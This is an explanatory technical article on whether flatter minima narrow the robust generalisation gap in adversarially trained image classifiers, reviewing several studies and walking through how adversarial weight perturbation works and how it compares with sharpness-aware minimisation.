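Theory leaves open whether flatter networks should have a smaller robust generalisation gap, so researchers have trained networks in many ways and compared them. Two studies, from 2020 and 2021, found a clear link. A much larger one from 2023 found almost none, and by some measures the sharper networks had the smaller gap. Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the images on which the studies measured flatness, the quantities they compared it with and the kinds of network they included.

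### One training run and five methods

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* plots the robust loss on training images along random directions, every 20 epochs, for a PreActResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Test robustness peaked at epoch 103. Until then, training and test robustness stayed close together and the loss curves were flat. Afterwards the gap widened, reaching 41 points by the end, and the curves became steeper.

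The learning rate fell by a factor of ten at epoch 100, so that drop might have caused both changes. But both also occurred under two smoother schedules, so an abrupt drop is not necessary. The gap became large only after epoch 120 with a cosine schedule and only after about epoch 175 with a cyclic one, and the curves steepened at those later times too. The learning rate could still be a common cause, because in all three runs it had fallen to about 0.04 or less by the time the gap opened. The same pattern appeared with two other architectures, on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and under an L2 limit.

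The researchers then compared plain adversarial training, run to the end, with TRADES, MART, RST and early stopping. All four alternatives had a smaller gap and a flatter curve, and the flatter the curve, the smaller the gap. The early-stopped network was the flattest and had the smallest gap, but it was not the most robust on test images. Its training robustness was only about 60%, compared with 84% after the full run. The researchers conclude that flatness narrows the gap, but raises test robustness only if training robustness is high.

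The comparison covers only five networks and relies on judging curves by eye. The early-stopped network had fitted its training data much less closely than the network trained to the end, which could by itself explain both its small gap and its flat curve.

### Flatness and robust test loss

Stutz and colleagues used their average-case and worst-case measures of flatness instead of the plots. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, mostly without early stopping, and varied the training method, activation function, regularisation and other settings. They estimated the robust error with AutoAttack and the robust loss with PGD, because AutoAttack stops when it finds an adversarial example and does not try to maximise the loss.

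In the baseline run, the robust test loss began to rise after epoch 60, and the network became sharper by both measures from then on. Across all the trained networks, average-case flatness had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss and a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.87. Worst-case flatness had a Pearson correlation of only 0.54. Stutz and colleagues think the worst-case measure is less comparable between methods because it depends more on the chosen size of the weight change. Early-stopped models from RobustBench, many with other architectures, were both flatter and more robust than the networks the researchers trained themselves.

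Stutz and colleagues used robust test loss as a stand-in for the gap because they assumed that deep networks can usually bring the robust training loss close to zero, but they point out that many of their own networks did not. They therefore also plotted the gap in loss itself, and the difference in test loss between the last epoch and the best one. Both tended to be smaller for flatter networks, though the paper does not report a correlation for either.

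### The gap in error

Their results table lists the robust training and test error of 19 networks, so we can compare flatness directly with the gap in error. A selection shows how varied the networks are. SiLU is an activation function that replaces ReLU, and label smoothing trains towards slightly softened labels.

| Change to the baseline | Robust training error (%) | Robust test error (%) | Gap (points) | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
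|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional unlabelled images | 43.2 | 48.9 | 5.7 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment | 47.9 | 54.0 | 6.1 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Weight clipping | 39.0 | 56.5 | 17.5 | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| Label noise | 30.0 | 56.2 | 26.2 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| TRADES | 15.8 | 56.7 | 40.9 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| SiLU | 5.6 | 60.0 | 54.4 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Label smoothing | 8.0 | 61.2 | 53.2 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| None | 10.7 | 62.8 | 52.1 | 1.21 | 6.48 |

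The rank correlations below are a new calculation from all 19 rows, not figures that Stutz and colleagues report.

| Quantity | Rank correlation with average-case flatness | Rank correlation with worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in robust error | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Robust training error | −0.87 | −0.63 |
| Robust test error | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The flatness hypothesis predicts a positive correlation between the flatness measures and the gap, because lower values mean flatter minima. Average-case flatness ranks models by their gap very well, and worst-case flatness does so moderately well. But the two measures rank models by test error equally well. The average-case measure does better on the gap because it follows training error more closely.

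Even this table has exceptions. The SiLU network is sharper on average than the baseline but has a lower test error. The network trained with weight clipping, which caps the size of individual weights, is quite sharp in the worst case, but its gap is a third of the baseline's.

### A comparison of 1,344 networks

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues tested whether such links hold over a much wider range of training settings. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, combining three architectures with four training methods (ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, TRADES and MART). They also used one or ten attack steps and four batch sizes, and trained with and without each of adversarial weight perturbation, random crops and flips, additional data, and early stopping.

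The gap, measured as the difference between accuracy on training and test images under PGD-10, ranged from 0 to about 70 points. Some networks resisted the attack on every training image, but none exceeded 65% accuracy on test images. Using AutoAttack instead would have taken at least a year on six graphics cards. On 30 RobustBench models, the gap under AutoAttack was almost linear in the gap under PGD, with two exceptions, so the choice of attack probably matters little here.

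Kim and colleagues computed each measure on the whole training set and compared it with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. Each pair of networks scores $+1$ if the network with the higher measure has the larger gap and $-1$ if it has the smaller gap, and $\tau$ is the average score over all pairs. At $\tau=-0.36$, the network with the higher measure has the smaller gap in 68% of pairs, ignoring ties.

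They tested several kinds of flatness:

- Average-case flatness follows the definition of Stutz and colleagues.
- One-step sharpness is the rise in loss after a single uphill step of length 0.1 in weight space. It comes in a plain version and one adjusted for the scale of the weights.
- Noise sensitivity is $1/\sigma'$, where $\sigma'$ is the largest random noise in the weights that raises the error by less than 10 percentage points.

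For all of these, a higher value means a sharper network, so the flatness hypothesis predicts a positive $\tau$ with the gap in each case. The appendix says that higher noise sensitivity means a flatter network, but this contradicts its own formula, since a network that tolerates more noise has a larger $\sigma'$ and a smaller $1/\sigma'$.

| Measure on training images | $\tau$ with gap, all networks | $\tau$ with gap, robust training loss at most 1.5 | $\tau$ with gap, similar robust training loss | $\tau$ with robust test accuracy, all networks |
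|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case flatness | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.42 |
| One-step sharpness, unattacked images | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| One-step sharpness, attacked images | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| Scale-adjusted sharpness, attacked images | −0.25 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Noise sensitivity, unattacked images | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| Noise sensitivity, attacked images | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.61 |
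| Input-gradient norm, unattacked images | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| Robust training loss | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.58 |

On the same scale, average-case flatness and the error gap have a $\tau$ of 0.67 in the 2021 table of 19 networks, compared with −0.36 here.

Only noise sensitivity on attacked images clearly supports the flatness hypothesis. Kim and colleagues say this is because the measure separates robust networks from non-robust ones. An ordinarily trained network gets nearly every attacked image wrong, so its error cannot rise by the 10 points used in the definition of noise sensitivity, however much noise is added to its weights. Its noise sensitivity is therefore close to zero. Its gap is also close to zero, because it is no more robust on training images than on test images.

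Ordinary training has no attack steps to vary, so 192 of the 1,344 networks must have been trained this way. About a quarter of all pairs therefore contain one ordinarily trained and one adversarially trained network. If the measure puts every such pair in the expected order, these pairs alone add about 0.25 to $\tau$. Restricting the comparison to networks with a robust training loss of at most 1.5 lowers $\tau$ from 0.59 to 0.26. Among networks with nearly equal robust training loss, the correlation is slightly negative.

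The input-gradient norm does better under these checks. It is the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the image, so it measures sensitivity to the input rather than the weights. Networks with larger input gradients tended to have smaller gaps, even when Kim and colleagues compared only networks with similar robust training loss.

They then examined more than 100 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The measures they describe as consistent on all three datasets are the input-gradient norm, the ordinary and robust training loss, and the average margin in predicted probability, none of which measures flatness.

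Their results conflict with those of Stutz and colleagues over the gap but largely agree on test robustness. Average-case flatness has a $\tau$ of −0.42 with robust test accuracy, so the flatter networks tended to be more robust on new images. The non-robust networks may contribute to this agreement, since $\tau$ was calculated over all 1,344 networks.

### Why a memorised training set can look flat

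Kim and colleagues measured flatness on training images, whereas Stutz and colleagues mainly used test images. The cross-entropy loss makes this difference important. For one image, let $z$ be the class scores, $p$ the predicted probabilities, $y$ the label written as a vector with a single 1, and $J$ the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. Differentiating the loss twice gives

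$$H=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J+\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla^2 z_k.$$

As the probability the network assigns to the right answer approaches 1, $p$ approaches $y$, so the matrix in the first term and every factor $p_k-y_k$ in the second approach zero. The curvature then approaches zero too, unless the scores become more sensitive to the weights at the same rate.

With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the probability of the correct class. The curvature is 0.09 at $p=0.9$, about 0.01 at $p=0.99$ and about 0.001 at $p=0.999$. The loss at those points is 0.105, 0.010 and 0.001. Once the loss is low, the two are almost equal, so the curvature mostly measures how well the network has fitted the image.

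A network that has memorised its training images, including their attacked versions, can therefore be very flat on them and still have a gap of 50 points. In Kim and colleagues' data, a lower robust training loss goes with a larger gap ($\tau$ = −0.78), so any flatness measure that shrinks with the training loss will tend to correlate negatively with the gap. Their clearest case fits this explanation. Among networks with low robust training loss and no early stopping, those with lower one-step sharpness on unattacked training images had larger gaps. With early stopping, which prevents most of the memorisation, the correlation was close to zero.

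Whether memorisation looks flat also depends on how far the weights move. In the two-class case, the robust loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the smallest margin the attacker can produce. Suppose one weight change halves this margin and a larger one reverses its sign.

| Worst margin | Probability of the correct class (%) | Robust loss | Rise if the margin halves | Rise if the margin reverses |
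|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1 | 0.127 | 0.186 | 2 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 0.002 | 0.046 | 6 |
| 12 | 99.999 | 0.000006 | 0.002 | 12 |

The most confident network is the flattest under the small weight change but the sharpest under the large one, which makes it confidently wrong. This may be why overfitted networks look sharp in the 2020 plots even on training images, since those plots extend to weight changes as large as the weights themselves. It would also explain why average-case flatness at a relative size of 0.5 still tracked robust test loss when Stutz and colleagues computed it on training images.

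The size of the change cannot explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues used the same relative size of 0.5 for average-case flatness, also on training images, and found a weakly negative correlation with the gap among networks with low robust training loss. Their mix of networks is the most likely reason for the rest.

Flatness on training images can also be a poor guide to flatness on test images. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* compares networks trained on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, some with random weight noise and others with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient after moving the weights in a direction that raises the loss. In the paper's plots, one network trained with noise had a flatter training loss than all the SAM networks, but two of the SAM networks had a flatter test loss than it did.

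Measuring flatness on test images avoids the problem of memorisation, but a correlation found that way does not show that one could have predicted the test loss from the training set alone.

### Loss and error can move separately

Stutz and colleagues mostly compared flatness with a loss, and Kim and colleagues with a gap in accuracy. A classifier that gives each of ten classes the same probability has a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Stutz and colleagues found robust test losses around 4 in overfitted networks, because these networks were confidently wrong on many attacked images. Above 2.3, lowering the loss mainly made the mistakes less confident and had little effect on the error rate.

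Confidence alone can produce a correlation between flatness and test loss. Suppose two networks make the same decisions, but every class score is twice as large in the second. For an image that the first network misclassifies with a margin of −2, the loss is 2.13 in the first network and 4.02 in the second. If a large weight change turns a margin of 2 into −2 in the first network, it turns a margin of 4 into −4 in the second, so the loss rises by 2 in the first and by 4 in the second. The second network has a higher test loss and is sharper under large weight changes, but its robust error matches the first network's on both the training set and the test set.

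Label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence, comes close to testing this on a real network. It made the loss flatter, lowering the average-case measure from 1.21 to 0.65, but the gap in error was 53.2 points, slightly larger than the baseline's 52.1. Stutz and colleagues also report that label smoothing lowered the robust test loss during overfitting without a similar improvement in error, so for this method at least, the flatter network's mistakes were less confident but hardly less frequent.

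Confidence cannot fully explain the correlation, since average-case flatness also has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the gap in error. But because of confidence, the figure of 0.85 for test loss is not direct evidence about the gap in accuracy.

### Mixing different kinds of network

A correlation can change sign when different groups of networks are pooled, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose three networks have sharpness values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and gaps of 50, 52 and 54 points. Three others, trained differently, have sharpness values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and gaps of 20, 22 and 24 points. Within each group, the sharper network in every pair has the larger gap, so $\tau=1$. Pooling the groups adds nine pairs in which the sharper network has the smaller gap. These outnumber the six pairs within the groups, so the combined $\tau$ is $(6-9)/15=-0.2$.

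An earlier study of ordinary training dealt with this by changing one setting at a time, computing $\tau$ while the others stayed fixed, and averaging over all the combinations. Kim and colleagues found that the results varied too much for the average to be very informative. For example, when only early stopping changed, the mean $\tau$ for average-case flatness was −0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.71. They therefore also fixed one setting and let all the others vary.

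Weight norms correlate more strongly with the robust generalisation gap when only networks of the same architecture are compared. The logarithm of the product of the layers' norms was roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for a Wide ResNet because the architectures differ. Its $\tau$ with the gap was 0.18 over all networks and averaged 0.37 within a single architecture.

For average-case flatness, fixing the number of attack steps changes the correlation with the gap the most. The overall $\tau$ of −0.36 shrinks to an average of −0.10 when the number of steps is fixed, and to 0.02 when the robust training loss must also be at most 1.5. Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training is a possible reason, because it leaves little gap in a network that may still be sharp, but Kim and colleagues do not test this.

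The case that sharper minima can have a smaller gap is therefore weaker than the correlation of −0.36 suggests, because much of that correlation comes from comparing networks that differ in more important ways than flatness. Without those comparisons, the correlation is near zero, which does not support the flatness hypothesis either.

Stutz and colleagues compared a much narrower selection of 19 networks. All were adversarially trained and had the same architecture, so the comparison avoids the largest confounders in the bigger study. But many of the training methods are regularisers, which make networks flatter and also stop them from fitting the training set.

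### How far the network has fitted its training data

In that table, robust training error ranges from 3.2% to 47.9%, a spread of almost 45 points, while robust test error varies by only 14 points. Most of the variation in the gap therefore comes from training error, and the rank correlation between the gap and training error is −0.98. Flatness may reflect how closely each network has fitted its training data.

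The networks fall into two groups with nothing in between:

| Networks | Robust training error (%) | Gap (points) | Average-case flatness | Rank correlation of gap and flatness within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30.0 to 47.9 | 5.7 to 26.2 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 3.2 to 20.8 | 40.2 to 57.9 | 0.57 to 1.71 | 0.70 |

Every network in the less fitted group is flatter than every network in the other, so much of the overall correlation comes from the difference between the groups. Within the closely fitted group the link is still fairly strong, but training error varies there too. A partial rank correlation, which removes the part that training error can account for, reduces the link between the gap and average-case flatness from 0.87 to about 0.2 over all 19 networks. With so few networks, 0.2 is compatible with no link at all. (These figures, too, are calculations from the table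 and do not appear in the paper.)

Kim and colleagues applied similar checks to far more networks. They sorted the networks into bins of robust training loss, each 0.1 wide, and computed $\tau$ inside each bin. The average $\tau$ was between −0.25 and 0.05 for every flatness measure. They also fitted a linear formula that predicts the gap from robust training loss and one other measure, using only networks with a robust training loss of at most 1.5. The formula explained 86% of the variance in the gap with the least useful measures, 87% with either average-case flatness or the number of parameters, and 91% with the input-gradient norm. Average-case flatness therefore added almost nothing to the prediction from training loss.

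Flatness was more informative in the same exercise for test robustness. The formula explained only 4% of the variance with the least useful measures and 12% with average-case flatness, but 48% with noise sensitivity on attacked images, the highest figure for any measure. Some forms of weight sensitivity therefore contain information about test robustness that the training loss lacks. The paper does not report whether these relationships are positive or negative, so the results do not show whether the flatter networks were more robust.

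None of this rules out flatness as a cause. A regulariser might flatten the loss, which in turn stops the network from memorising hard images. In that case, adjusting for training error would remove part of the effect of flatness. Or the regulariser might prevent memorisation directly, with flatness as a by-product. Both accounts predict the same correlations, so only an experiment that deliberately changes flatness could distinguish them.

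### Results from ordinary training

Doubts about flatness also arose in ordinary training. According to Kim and colleagues, who cite it as concurrent work, *A modern look at the relationship between sharpness and generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) found that sharpness did not reliably indicate generalisation, and that flatter solutions did worse on data from a different distribution. Matthias Hein co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 study that found the link in adversarial training.

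The question has stayed open since then. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) reports a consistent correlation between a new flatness measure and the ordinary generalisation gap in several architectures. The measure predicted the gap better as the share of wrong training labels rose. This result may be relevant to adversarial training, which may itself create label noise, but the study concerns ordinary training.

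### A flatter network that is less robust

Cao and colleagues conclude that flatter networks are not always more robust. They studied adversarial training spread over 16 agents. In the centralised version, the agents jointly update a single network. In the decentralised versions, called consensus and diffusion, each agent trains its own copy on its own share of the data and averages its weights with those of its neighbours. Their theory predicts that decentralised training favours flatter minima when batches are large and the attack is weak, but this prediction does not extend to stronger attacks.

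They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and plotted the robust loss along random directions, averaged over several of them. At an attack limit of 3/255, the decentralised networks were both flatter and more robust. At 8/255 the diffusion network was noticeably sharper than the centralised one, but it was still more robust. With 128 images per agent in each batch, the results under AutoAttack were:

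| Attack limit | Training | Best checkpoint (%) | Final checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | Centralised | 60.97 | 59.55 |
| 3/255 | Consensus | 71.90 | 69.18 |
| 3/255 | Diffusion | 70.70 | 68.52 |
| 8/255 | Centralised | 35.89 | 35.86 |
| 8/255 | Consensus | 45.16 | 43.05 |
| 8/255 | Diffusion | 44.46 | 38.71 |

Cao and colleagues explain the result at 8/255 by differences in training error. The centralised method, which used an effective batch of 2,048 images, fitted the training set noticeably worse than the decentralised ones. Its network lost almost no robustness between the best and final checkpoints. The diffusion network lost almost six points but still ended more robust, at 38.7% against 35.9%.

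The centralised network's accuracy is low by the usual standards for CIFAR-10, which Cao and colleagues attribute mainly to the large batches, so this is a comparison with a poorly trained network. The poor training makes the comparison informative. Like the early-stopped network from 2020, the centralised network is flat and fitted its training data less closely, but here the fit was so much worse that the flatter network was clearly less robust on new images.

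## How adversarial weight perturbation works

Comparing finished networks does not settle whether flatness causes a smaller gap, because the networks differ in many other ways. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) deliberately changes flatness by adding one step to adversarial training. The training program temporarily moves the weights in a direction that raises the robust loss, then computes the training gradient at the shifted weights.

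### The objective

Test robustness depends on both the robust loss on training images and the gap. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, which introduced the method, therefore adds a sharpness term to the robust loss $\rho(w)$. For a change $v$ to the weights, the sharpness is the rise in robust loss, $\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)$. The sum simplifies:

$$\rho(w)+\big[\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)\big]=\rho(w+v).$$

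Minimising the robust loss plus the sharpness is therefore the same as minimising the robust loss at the changed weights. AWP takes $v$ to be the worst change within a limit, which gives

$$\min_w\ \max_{v}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|\ \text{ for every layer } l.$$

Stutz and colleagues later used the same relative limit to measure worst-case flatness, so AWP's sharpness term is worst-case flatness on the training images. A single absolute limit would have the rescaling problem, and it would also suit some layers and not others, because the typical size of the weights varies between layers.

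Because of this simplification, the objective does not always favour the network that fits its training images better. A network with a robust loss of 0.5 and a sharpness of 0.5 has an objective of 1.0, and so does one with a robust loss of 0.9 and a sharpness of 0.1. In the published reviews of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, one reviewer objected that training could reduce the sharpness term by raising $\rho(w)$, and suggested using the term's absolute value or square. The absolute value would change nothing, because the worst allowed weight change never lowers the loss, so the term is never negative. But the reviewer identified a real weakness, since AWP can make a network flatter while making its fit worse.

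### One training step

With the default settings, the training program does the following for each batch of images:

1. Attack each image with ten steps of PGD against the current weights $w$.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights. Call its part in layer $l$ $g_l$.
3. Move every layer uphill by the full distance the limit allows:
$$v_l=\gamma\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}.$$
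4. Compute the gradient again on the same attacked images, this time at $w+v$.
5. Subtract $v$ to restore the original weights, and apply the new gradient to them:
$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\rho_B(w+v).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho_B$ is the average loss on the attacked batch. In the paper, the last step instead applies the gradient at $w+v$ and then subtracts $v$, which gives the same result.

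The algorithm can also take several ascent steps. With $K$ steps, each has a relative size of $\gamma/K$, and a projection shrinks $v_l$ back to length $\gamma\|w_l\|$ if it exceeds that limit. A single step puts $v_l$ exactly on the limit, so no projection is needed.

PGD attacked the images at $w$, so they are slightly out of date by step 4, and the loss on them can understate the robust loss at the moved weights $w+v$. The same error can occur when researchers measure flatness on fixed adversarial examples. To reduce it, the program can repeat steps 1 to 3, attacking the images at $w+v$ and then adjusting $v$.

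### One change per image, one change per batch

Each image has its own $\delta_i$, which affects only the loss on that image, so the attacker can maximise the average loss by maximising each image's loss separately. The weight change $v$ affects the loss on every image, so the program has to choose a single $v$ to maximise the average loss.

A separate weight change for each image could raise the average loss further, but no single network would have all of those losses. The paper says that the two maximisations are not exchangeable. More precisely, the maximum over the weight change $v$ and the average over images cannot be swapped.

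In the objective, one $v$ applies to the whole training set. Computing that $v$ would require a pass through all the images before every update, so AWP instead computes a new $v$ from each batch.

### An update with a single weight

For example, suppose a linear classifier has one weight, $w=2$, and one training example, $x=1$ with label $y=+1$. The loss is logistic, $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, the attack limit is $\epsilon=0.2$, the relative size of the weight perturbation is $\gamma=0.01$ and the learning rate is 0.1.

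1. The attack lowers the input to 0.8. The margin is $2\times0.8=1.6$ and the loss is 0.1839.
2. The gradient with respect to the weight is $-0.8/(1+e^{1.6})=-0.1344$.
3. The gradient is negative, so lowering the weight raises the loss. The perturbation is $-0.01\times2=-0.02$, which moves the weight to 1.98.
4. At 1.98 the margin is 1.584, the loss is 0.1866 and the gradient is $-0.1362$.
5. The program restores the weight to 2 and applies the new gradient, giving $2+0.1\times0.1362=2.01362$.

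Ordinary adversarial training would have moved the weight to 2.01344. The program has to remove the perturbation because otherwise it would apply the gradient at 1.98, and the weight would end at 1.99362. That is further from the solution than its starting value, because the ascent step is longer than the training step.

The gradient changes because the loss is curved. The curvature at $w=2$ is 0.0894, and multiplying it by the perturbation of $-0.02$ gives $-0.0018$, the difference between the two gradients. The only effect in this example is a training step that is 1.3% longer, as if the learning rate had been 0.1013. With one weight, AWP cannot turn the update in a different direction. The example also has no sharp and flat minima to choose between. As the weight grows, the loss and its curvature both fall towards zero, so reducing one never conflicts with reducing the other.

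Two weights are enough to show a change of direction. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(w_1^2+100\,w_2^2)$, which is 100 times as curved along the second weight as along the first. At $(1,\,0.01)$ the gradient is $(1,\,1)$, so ordinary training changes both weights equally. Treat the two weights as one layer, with $\gamma=0.01$. The perturbation is about 0.0071 in each weight, and the gradient at the perturbed point is $(1.007,\,1.707)$. The update along the flat direction hardly changes, but along the sharp one it grows by 71%. For small perturbations in general,

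$$\nabla\rho(w+v)\approx\nabla\rho(w)+Hv,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, so the extra term is largest where $v$ points along sharp directions. Even this example is limited, because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere and there is no flatter region for training to find.

### Cost and number of steps

Two of the paper's reviewers expected AWP to at least double the computation needed for training, but the measured increase was about 8%. Training with PGD-10 needs ten backward passes to attack the images and one to update the weights, and AWP adds a twelfth. The relative increase would be larger for attacks that use fewer backward passes. In single-step adversarial training, for example, AWP would raise the total from two to three.

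The paper tested the design with a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using PGD-10 in training and PGD-20 in testing. One, five and ten ascent steps on the weights gave almost the same test robustness. Repeating the cycle of image and weight attacks two or three times took much more computation and improved little on the 55.39% robustness from a single cycle. So the out-of-date images do little harm at this perturbation size.

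### How large the perturbation should be

In the same setting, AWP clearly improved test robustness for $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.005, both with plain adversarial training and with TRADES. A separate comparison using only plain adversarial training extends the useful range to 0.01. The best value within that range is uncertain, because the paper reports the same test robustness, 55.39%, for $\gamma=0.01$ in one experiment and for $\gamma=0.005$ in another. Measuring the perturbation's size with the L1 norm instead of the L2 norm made almost no difference.

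As $\gamma$ rose from 0 to 0.02, the curves of robust loss along random directions became flatter and the robust generalisation gap shrank. But at 0.02 the network's robustness fell on both training and test images, because a perturbation this large makes the training set hard to fit.

This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated methods, because only $\gamma$ changes between the runs. It shows that increasing the weight perturbation flattens the loss and narrows the gap. But $\gamma$ also affects how closely the network fits its training images, and that alone could narrow the gap. The experiment therefore does not establish that flatness causes the narrowing.

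### Adversarial and random weight changes

The program could instead perturb the weights at random, which needs no extra gradient. The paper compares networks trained this way, with relative perturbation sizes from 0.0001 to 2, with networks trained using AWP.

| Perturbation during training | Relative size | Robust loss around the final weights | Test robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 to 0.01 | Flatter | Clearly higher |
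| Adversarial | 0.02 | Flattest of the AWP networks | Falls |
| Random | Up to 0.3 | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Random | 0.6 and above | Flatter | Falls |

Random changes to the weights had to be 200 times as large as AWP's to make the loss about as flat (a relative size of 1, compared with $\gamma=0.005$), because random changes mostly miss the sharpest directions.

Random changes as long as the weight vector itself disrupt training. In a layer with many weights, a random change is almost perpendicular to the weight vector, so if the two have equal length, about half of the squared length of the perturbed vector is noise. The network then has to fit the training images with these noisy weights, and training robustness drops severely. An AWP perturbation with $\gamma=0.005$ has a squared length of only 0.0025% of that of the weights.

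Two networks can be about equally flat along random directions but differ in test robustness because one fits its training data much better. Training with random weight changes of relative size 1 and AWP with $\gamma=0.005$ produced similarly flat losses, yet test robustness fell with the random changes and rose with AWP.

### The TRADES version

AWP works with other adversarial training losses, because the program can perturb the weights to raise whatever loss it is minimising. For TRADES, the loss on a batch of $m$ images is

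$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{w+v}(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{w+v}(x_i)\,\|\,f_{w+v}(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big],$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and KL is the divergence between the output probabilities on the unattacked and attacked images. The image attack and the weight attack now have different goals. PGD changes each image to maximise the divergence alone, and the label plays no part. The ascent step on the weights raises the whole loss, including the cross-entropy on unattacked images. TRADES with AWP therefore also flattens the ordinary loss, which never appears in plain adversarial training with AWP.

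The two parts of the TRADES loss can push the weight perturbation in opposite directions. In the single-weight example, the cross-entropy on the unattacked input has a gradient of $-0.119$, so lowering the weight increases the cross-entropy. The divergence has a gradient of $+0.003$, because a larger weight makes the output more sensitive to the attack. With $\beta=6$, the total gradient is $-0.101$, so the perturbation is still $-0.02$. It would be $+0.02$ if it targeted the divergence alone.

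Training with MART and AWP uses the ordinary classification loss for the PGD attack on the images, and the full MART loss to perturb and update the weights. RST applies the TRADES loss to labelled images and to extra images with machine-generated labels, so its AWP version follows the one for TRADES.

### How AWP differs from sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). SAM makes almost the same update as AWP, but in ordinary training. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) contrasts SAM, which perturbs only the weights, with adversarial training, which perturbs the images. AWP perturbs both. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes AWP as sharpness-aware minimisation applied to adversarial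 training, which is a fair summary, although the two methods limit the weight change differently.

| Part of the update | AWP | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Robust loss on attacked images | Ordinary loss on unattacked images |
| Limit on the weight change | $\Vert v_l\Vert\le\gamma\Vert w_l\Vert$ in each layer | $\Vert v\Vert\le r$ for the whole network |
| Ascent step | $v_l=\gamma\Vert w_l\Vert\,g_l/\Vert g_l\Vert$ | $v=r\,g/\Vert g\Vert$ |
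| Images that share one weight change | The batch | The batch, or the part of it on one processor |
| Gradient for the update | At $w+v$, treating $v$ as fixed | At $w+v$, treating $v$ as fixed |
| Backward passes per update | 12 instead of 11 with PGD-10 | 2 instead of 1 |

Because SAM and AWP limit weight changes differently, they can divide the same total change between layers in opposite ways. Suppose one layer has weights of length 10 and a gradient of length 0.1, and another has weights of length 1 and a gradient of length 1. With $r=0.05$, SAM moves the first layer by 0.005 and the second by 0.050, in proportion to the length of each layer's gradient. With $\gamma=0.005$, AWP moves the first by 0.050 and the second by 0.005, in proportion to the length of each layer's weights.

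In the rescaling example with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, SAM's fixed radius also makes its objective lower at $(1,1)$ than at the equivalent minimum $(10,\,0.1)$, while AWP's limit makes its objective equal at both.

Neither method computes the exact gradient of its objective, because $v$ depends on $w$. To save time, Foret and colleagues left out the terms that account for this dependence, then tested the effect of including them. The two versions of the update pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training and diverged near the end. The network trained without the extra terms had the lower test error, and they could not explain why.

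AWP's limit on the perturbation grows with the weights, and its practical update also leaves out this dependence. In the single-weight example, the worst perturbed weight is always $0.99w$, so the exact gradient is $0.99\times(-0.1362)=-0.1348$. Most of the difference between AWP's $-0.1362$ and the ordinary $-0.1344$ therefore comes from treating $v$ as fixed. With SAM's fixed radius, the perturbation here would stay at $-0.02$ when $w$ changed slightly, and the gradient would be exact. The exact AWP objective penalises large weights because they allow large perturbations, but the practical update omits this penalty.

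The number of images that share a weight change also matters. Foret and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and computed a separate weight change for each group of $m$ images. Training with smaller groups tended to improve generalisation, and sharpness measured with smaller groups better predicted the ordinary generalisation gap. If this also holds for robust loss, computing $v$ from each batch, which takes less computation than computing one $v$ for the whole training set, may also work better.

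AWP applies the same relative limit to every layer. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, argue that this is not ideal for large models, whose layers differ greatly in sharpness. They fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by training small additions to its frozen weights. Each addition is a product of two narrow matrices, and the weight perturbation has the same form. The perturbation uses wider matrices in layers with higher estimated curvature, so it can move their weights in more directions at once. The method also has a loss term that keeps image features stable, so its overall results do not isolate the benefit of adapting the perturbation to each layer.

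### Why a single ascent step can be enough

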